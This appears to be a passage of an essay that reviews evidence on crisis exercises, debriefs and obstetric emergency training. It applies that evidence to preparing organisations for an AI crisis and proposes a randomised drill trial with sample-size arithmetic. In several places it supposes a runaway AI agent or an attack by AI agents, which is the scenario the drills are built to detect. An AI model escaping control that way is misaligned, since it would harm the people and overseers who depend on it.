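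However, knowledge may have little to do with how well a team performs. In a related British study, 19 teams of six treated a simulated patient with eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that causes seizures. Teams whose members knew more were no quicker to give the right drug. The quicker teams announced the emergency earlier and more often repeated instructions back to confirm them. Their members also left the room less often, typically three times rather than six. With only 19 teams, the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit from knowledge. Still, an AI company that tests its readiness by quizzing staff on the incident plan may learn little about how they would behave in a crisis.

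### Trying the task again

The largest body of evidence about later performance concerns debriefs, the structured reviews that teams hold after an exercise or a real task. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 people or teams. Debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people or teams typically differ from one another). Excluding three extreme results lowered the average to 0.54.

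The paper describes the effect size of 0.67 as a 25% improvement, meaning that an average team with a debrief would do better than about 75% of the teams without one, instead of 50%. The improvement in a team's time could be much smaller than 25%. If teams without a debrief took 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, an average team with one would take about 53 minutes, not 45.

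Keiser and Arthur combined 61 studies in 2021 and found a larger effect, 0.79, although they counted several measures of training success. Both results are encouraging, but the underlying studies have weaknesses. Of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples, 40 involved simulated tasks and only six real ones, though the average effect for real tasks was still 0.56. Many studies did not assign participants at random, and studies that relied on subjective ratings found much larger effects (1.07) than those with objective measures (0.58). ACU, an Australian university, rates the 2013 evidence as modest in quality because the underlying studies varied in quality and their results differed widely.

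Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also found that debriefs with a facilitator were about three times as effective as those without. But only two of the samples, totaling 53 people or teams, had no facilitator, so this finding is a weak basis for hiring one.

The debriefs took 18 minutes on average, and researchers measured performance again afterwards. Most AI exercises leave out that second measurement. RAND's sessions, for example, end after players discuss their earlier decisions. An organiser could then have the players replay the first half-hour with a new scenario. This would take little extra effort and would show whether the discussion had changed how they worked.

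### Eight weeks before the Manchester bombing

On 22 March 2017, 108 health service staff, mainly commanders, took part in Exercise Elsa, a one-day tabletop exercise in Manchester with about 400 fictional casualties. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff worked in real time through a simulated bombing and shooting at the city's airport, with 187 casualties. Both exercises used a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment.

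Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed health staff who had responded to that attack or to two attacks in London. Of the 86 who replied, 79 had responded in Manchester. Of the same 86, 36 had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. The researchers compared these two groups on 18 ratings of things such as training, communication and equipment. The only clear difference was that those who had taken part in an exercise rated their own training higher, at 3.6 against 3.1. The two groups rated their personal performance in the response almost the same, at 4.1 and 3.9.

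The paper claims "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. This overstates the evidence, which is what staff said about themselves and their organisations. Staff who valued the exercises may also have been more likely to reply.

The exercises may still have helped, despite the similar ratings. Staff who had taken part in the exercises worked alongside staff who had not, and one said that colleagues had been glad to have someone there who knew what to do. If participants helped everyone around them, comparing the two groups would miss much of the benefit.

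The interviews give a better reason to believe that the exercises helped. Officials were still developing the casualty plan when the bomb went off, and one responder said they would not have decided to use it without the confidence gained from Socrates. The plan set out how many patients each hospital would take, so ambulance controllers did not have to phone and ask. The main benefit may therefore have come from testing the plan, which would have helped trained and untrained staff alike.

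Of the 28 people who had attended Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa. This may mean that practising in real time is more useful than discussion. But Elsa was mainly for commanders, whose jobs on the night were different, so the survey is not a fair test of the two formats.

The timing was also unusually favourable. English hospitals must hold a major live exercise every three years. If an attack is equally likely on any day, the chance that it comes within eight weeks of the last exercise is about 5%. One participant panicked for a couple of minutes, found the card listing what to do, and then "fell into training mode". The participant did not know whether this would have happened six months after the exercise.

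### What maternity wards can count

Childbirth offers a better test because large hospitals have enough emergencies to count. The PROMPT course began in 2000 at Southmead Hospital in Bristol. Draycott and colleagues (2006) compared babies born there before and after the training. They counted low Apgar scores five minutes after birth. The score rates a newborn's condition out of 10. Later trials assigned training at random. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 favours training, and the range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval.

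| Place | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bristol | Before and after training, 19,460 births | Low Apgar scores fell from 0.86% of births to 0.44% |
| Scotland | 12 maternity units trained in random order, 87,204 births | Odds of a low Apgar score 0.79 (0.63 to 1.01) by planned training date, 1.01 (0.84 to 1.22) by actual date |
| Netherlands | Maternity units assigned at random | Odds of injury to babies from shoulder dystocia 0.50 (0.25 to 0.99) |
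| Uganda | Seven groups of doctors at one hospital trained in random order, 17,496 births | Odds of a mother or baby dying 0.98 (0.86 to 1.12) |

At the Bristol hospital, which has about 6,500 births a year, the fall works out to about 27 fewer babies with low scores each year. That would be very impressive if training caused all of it, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of training from anything else that changed at the same time.

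In the Scottish trial, the share of babies with low scores rose from 1.32% before training to 1.59% afterwards, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have misleadingly suggested that the course harmed them. Once the researchers allowed for changes over time, they found no clear effect in either direction. Papageorgiou and colleagues, whose own hospital uses the course, list the trial under "worsened outcomes", which is too harsh.

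The Scottish units may have failed to repeat Bristol's success because they did not deliver the full course. Two units never introduced it, and others left out important parts, including the session on shoulder dystocia, in which a baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth. The investigators also doubted that the units had trained 90–95% of their staff within a year, as more successful hospitals had. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well the full course works, but it's a good guide to what happens when a health service asks many hospitals to adopt it. A government that told 15 agencies to rehearse an AI crisis should expect similar variation in how fully they did so.

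A hospital in Uganda could not afford to train everyone, so it trained 57 doctors who coordinated emergency care. *Mono-Professional Simulation-Based Obstetric Training in a Low-Resource Setting* (van Tetering, de Vries and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training whole teams might have worked better. An AI company that rehearses only with its executives would take a similar risk, because engineers and security staff have to find the problem and carry out the decision.

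Broader reviews also disagree. *Impact of Simulation-Based Training on Maternal and Neonatal Outcomes in Delivery Rooms* (Raeymaekers, Balant and colleagues, 2026) combined eight studies with more than 177,000 deliveries, and found that bad outcomes fell from 6.9% before training to 3.8% afterwards. But a Cochrane review of 11 randomised trials, covering obstetrics and other emergency care, found low-certainty evidence that interactive training may make little or no difference to survival. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education*, a review published in September 2026, still describes most of the research on patient outcomes as small, single-site and unblinded.

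The randomised trials deserve more weight than the before-and-after comparisons, and their results are much less favourable. A real benefit is still possible, especially where nearly all staff train together and often, but the trials make it hard to believe that an organisation can halve its bad outcomes just by buying a course.

### Can a cabinet learn like a maternity team?

In simulations of shoulder dystocia, the proportion of trainees who delivered the baby successfully rose from 43% before training to 83% afterwards, but this emergency is better suited to practice than an AI crisis. It occurs in about 2% of births, so a hospital the size of Southmead would see around 130 cases a year. Staff follow an agreed sequence of manoeuvres and know within minutes whether it has worked. A prime minister might face one runaway AI system in a career, with no agreed sequence to follow, and might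 not know for years whether ordering a shutdown was right.

Practice also seems to help with much rarer emergencies. When the umbilical cord slips out ahead of the baby, it can cut off the baby's oxygen. One study that Papageorgiou and colleagues describe found 34 eligible cases in the seven years before training and 28 in the seven years after. That is four or five a year, so an individual midwife might go years without seeing one. After the training, the time from diagnosis to delivery fell from 25 minutes to 14. This was another before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that people can prepare for emergencies they have hardly ever handled.

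Beginners may also have more to gain than experts. *Impact of in situ simulation training on quality of postnatal stabilization* reports on a hospital that held an average of 2.6 training sessions a week for four months. Two evaluators who watched videos of real care saw no change in teamwork, which had already been very good. Carlström cites a 2004 article by Perry that found exercises had rather limited effects on professional emergency workers. Most officials who would handle an AI crisis have never handled one, so they probably still have room to improve.

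The problem with this argument is that the maternity staff already knew they had to deliver the baby quickly, and practice made them faster. In an AI crisis, people may disagree about whether to isolate a data centre, shut down a cloud provider or wait for more evidence, so practice that only speeds up their decision could lead them to make the wrong one sooner.

General teamwork skills also transfer less well than people might hope. Siassakos, Crofts and colleagues, in *The active components of effective training in obstetric emergencies*, report that training designed for childbirth, with teamwork built in, was linked to better outcomes for babies, but team training borrowed from aviation was not when hospitals used it on its own. Teamwork skills practised in a pandemic exercise may likewise not carry over to an attack by AI agents.

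The Dutch researchers also estimated that the benefits of training diminished after about three months. In their model, one refresher session prevented about eight bad outcomes per 1,000 births, and three sessions prevented about 11. Other studies found that many staff kept their practical skills for six to 12 months. Even by these more optimistic findings, an annual exercise would leave some participants out of practice for part of the year.

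The case for applying these results to an AI crisis is therefore strongest for procedural tasks, such as recognising that something is wrong, declaring an emergency, finding the official with authority and giving that person the facts. These tasks have fairly clear standards of success, and a team can practise them repeatedly and get feedback the same day. None of these studies shows that rehearsal makes people better at a different kind of decision, such as whether to confront another country or shut down an industry.

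### When practice makes things worse

An exercise can also make people overconfident. In Manchester, staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better trained but did not rate their performance higher. This could reflect false confidence, or it could be because they had helped their untrained colleagues. Researchers could test for overconfidence directly by asking participants how quickly they expect to respond to an unannounced drill, then comparing the prediction with the result. If an exercise cuts a team's predicted time from 60 minutes to 20 but its actual time only from 60 to 50, the team has become overconfident. There seems to be no such study of crisis committees.

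The Dutch trial raises a different concern, that training may make people quicker to take drastic action. Trained units more often gave large blood transfusions, blocked blood vessels or removed the womb to treat severe bleeding after birth. The investigators thought the training had encouraged staff to treat bleeding more actively, as intended, so they left severe bleeding out of the main measure of harm. They may be right, because prompt treatment can save a woman's life, but some women may have had major treatment they did not need.

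Organisers of an AI exercise could face the same problem. If officials who have practised shutdowns order more of them, the organisers could call this better preparation or overreaction. They need to decide in advance which shutdowns would be justified.

Training for the wrong crisis could also slow a team down. Suppose practice saves a team 30 minutes when the real emergency resembles the drill, but adds 60 minutes when it does not. The practice saves time on average only if the chance of a close match is above two-thirds. If more varied scenarios cut the delay from a mismatch to 10 minutes, the chance would only need to be above one in four.

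### A trial for AI crisis teams

Researchers could run a trial that measures how long trained and untrained teams take to notify the right official during an unannounced drill. Notification speed matters in a real crisis, and it can be timed without judging whether the team made a wise decision. Comparing trained and untrained governments in real AI disasters isn't practical, because researchers would have to wait for enough disasters to occur.

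In such a trial, each team would consist of the people an organisation would call in a crisis, such as an engineer, a security manager, a lawyer and an executive. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would do a tabletop exercise with a debrief, and the other half would spend the same time reading the response plan and contact list. If the second group did not get these documents, the exercise teams might do better simply because they had been given the right telephone number.

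Six months later, the organisers would plant evidence of a runaway AI agent in a copy of each team's computer logs. They should start timing when the evidence appears, not when somebody reports it, because timing from recognition would have left out OpenAI's nine-day delay in July 2026. They could record the time to recognition separately, then stop timing when the correct official confirms receiving the main facts.

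Tests should also include some harmless faults. Suppose trained teams notify the official in 20 minutes instead of 40, but also report three out of ten harmless faults instead of one. An official who deals with hundreds of organisations might prefer the slower teams because they raise fewer false alarms.

The number of teams needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. They first express the effect, *d*, as the difference between the groups' average times divided by the standard deviation. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the number of teams in each group is roughly:

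*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The formula includes the 2 because both groups' averages are uncertain. If notification times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, an improvement of 10 minutes is an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. Detecting it takes about 63 teams in each group, or 126 altogether.

With four teams in each group, the number that played RAND's Robot Insurgency, the formula gives a smallest detectable effect of about 2 standard deviations, or an improvement of 40 minutes. An exact calculation for such small groups gives about 2.4, or 48 minutes. Very few kinds of training have an effect that large. The average effect of debriefs was 0.67, which would take 35 teams in each group to detect.

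The trial would need fewer teams if each team also did a drill before the training. If teams that are slow in the first drill also tend to be slow in the last, researchers can adjust for how fast each team was at the start. With a correlation of 0.7 between a team's two times, the trial would need about half as many teams, 32 per group instead of 63. The leading AI companies still could not supply 64 separate crisis teams, and several teams from one company would share the same managers and habits. The researchers would also have to recruit teams from cloud providers, banks, power companies and government departments.

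Some organisations would refuse to join a group that gets no exercise. The Scottish trial dealt with this by offering the course to every unit in a random order. According to its protocol, *THISTLE*, three groups of four units were to start six months apart, so the units still waiting could serve as a comparison.

That design works only if participants are willing to wait. In Uganda, the first three groups of doctors trained on schedule, but the other four heard about the training from colleagues and asked to go sooner, so the organisers trained all four in the same week. A real AI attack halfway through a trial would probably prompt the same request from every company on the waiting list. Recruiting separate organisations, rather than several teams from one, would at least make it harder for participants to discuss the training with each other.

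The researchers should also say in advance whether they will compare teams by the training they were assigned or the training they completed. In Scotland, this choice changed the estimated odds ratio from 0.79 to 1.01. Comparing teams by their random assignment is safer, because organisations that keep to the schedule may be better run in other ways.

A successful trial would show that rehearsal helps teams notify the right official faster, but not that the official then makes a better decision. Faster notification would be useful on its own, because an official who hears about a runaway agent a day earlier has more options.

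### What one organisation can measure

A company or department that can't join a trial can still test itself with repeated unannounced drills. As a rough estimate from the same formula, 12 drills before a change in training and 12 after could detect an improvement of about 23 minutes if the standard deviation is 20 minutes. At one drill a month, this would take two years.

Each drill would also give staff practice, so the company could not tell how much of the improvement came from the new training. This would matter more to a researcher than to a company that only wants to be faster. Some drills should be held at night or on weekends, when the usual staff are away.

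*Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2025) found that cheaper simulations can teach hospital staff many of the same things as full-scale exercises, including how to make decisions and find gaps in plans. An AI company could rehearse with a copy of its logs and a few phone calls instead of shutting down a real data centre.

Having outsiders score some of the drills would help. *Improving Mass Casualty Event Response* describes how Yoseftal Hospital in Israel designed a training programme around the findings of independent evaluators, who had watched a national health department exercise there in October 2023. Starting with the evaluation let the hospital train for observed weaknesses instead of those its managers expected.

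Organisations can also track whether they fix the problems an exercise reveals. In Mexico, 450 health workers at 12 hospitals trained for childbirth emergencies and set goals for improving their hospitals. *Team training in obstetric and neonatal emergencies using highly realistic simulation* reports that teams met an average of 58.8% of these goals. The figure does not show that patients benefited, and a team could raise it by choosing easy goals. Most organisers of AI exercises, however, have published even less about what happened afterwards.

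A stricter measure would count a problem as fixed only when the solution works in a later drill. If a company finds that nobody can reach the duty officer on a Sunday, it should close the matter only after someone calls the new number on a Sunday and the duty officer answers, not as soon as someone updates the contact list.
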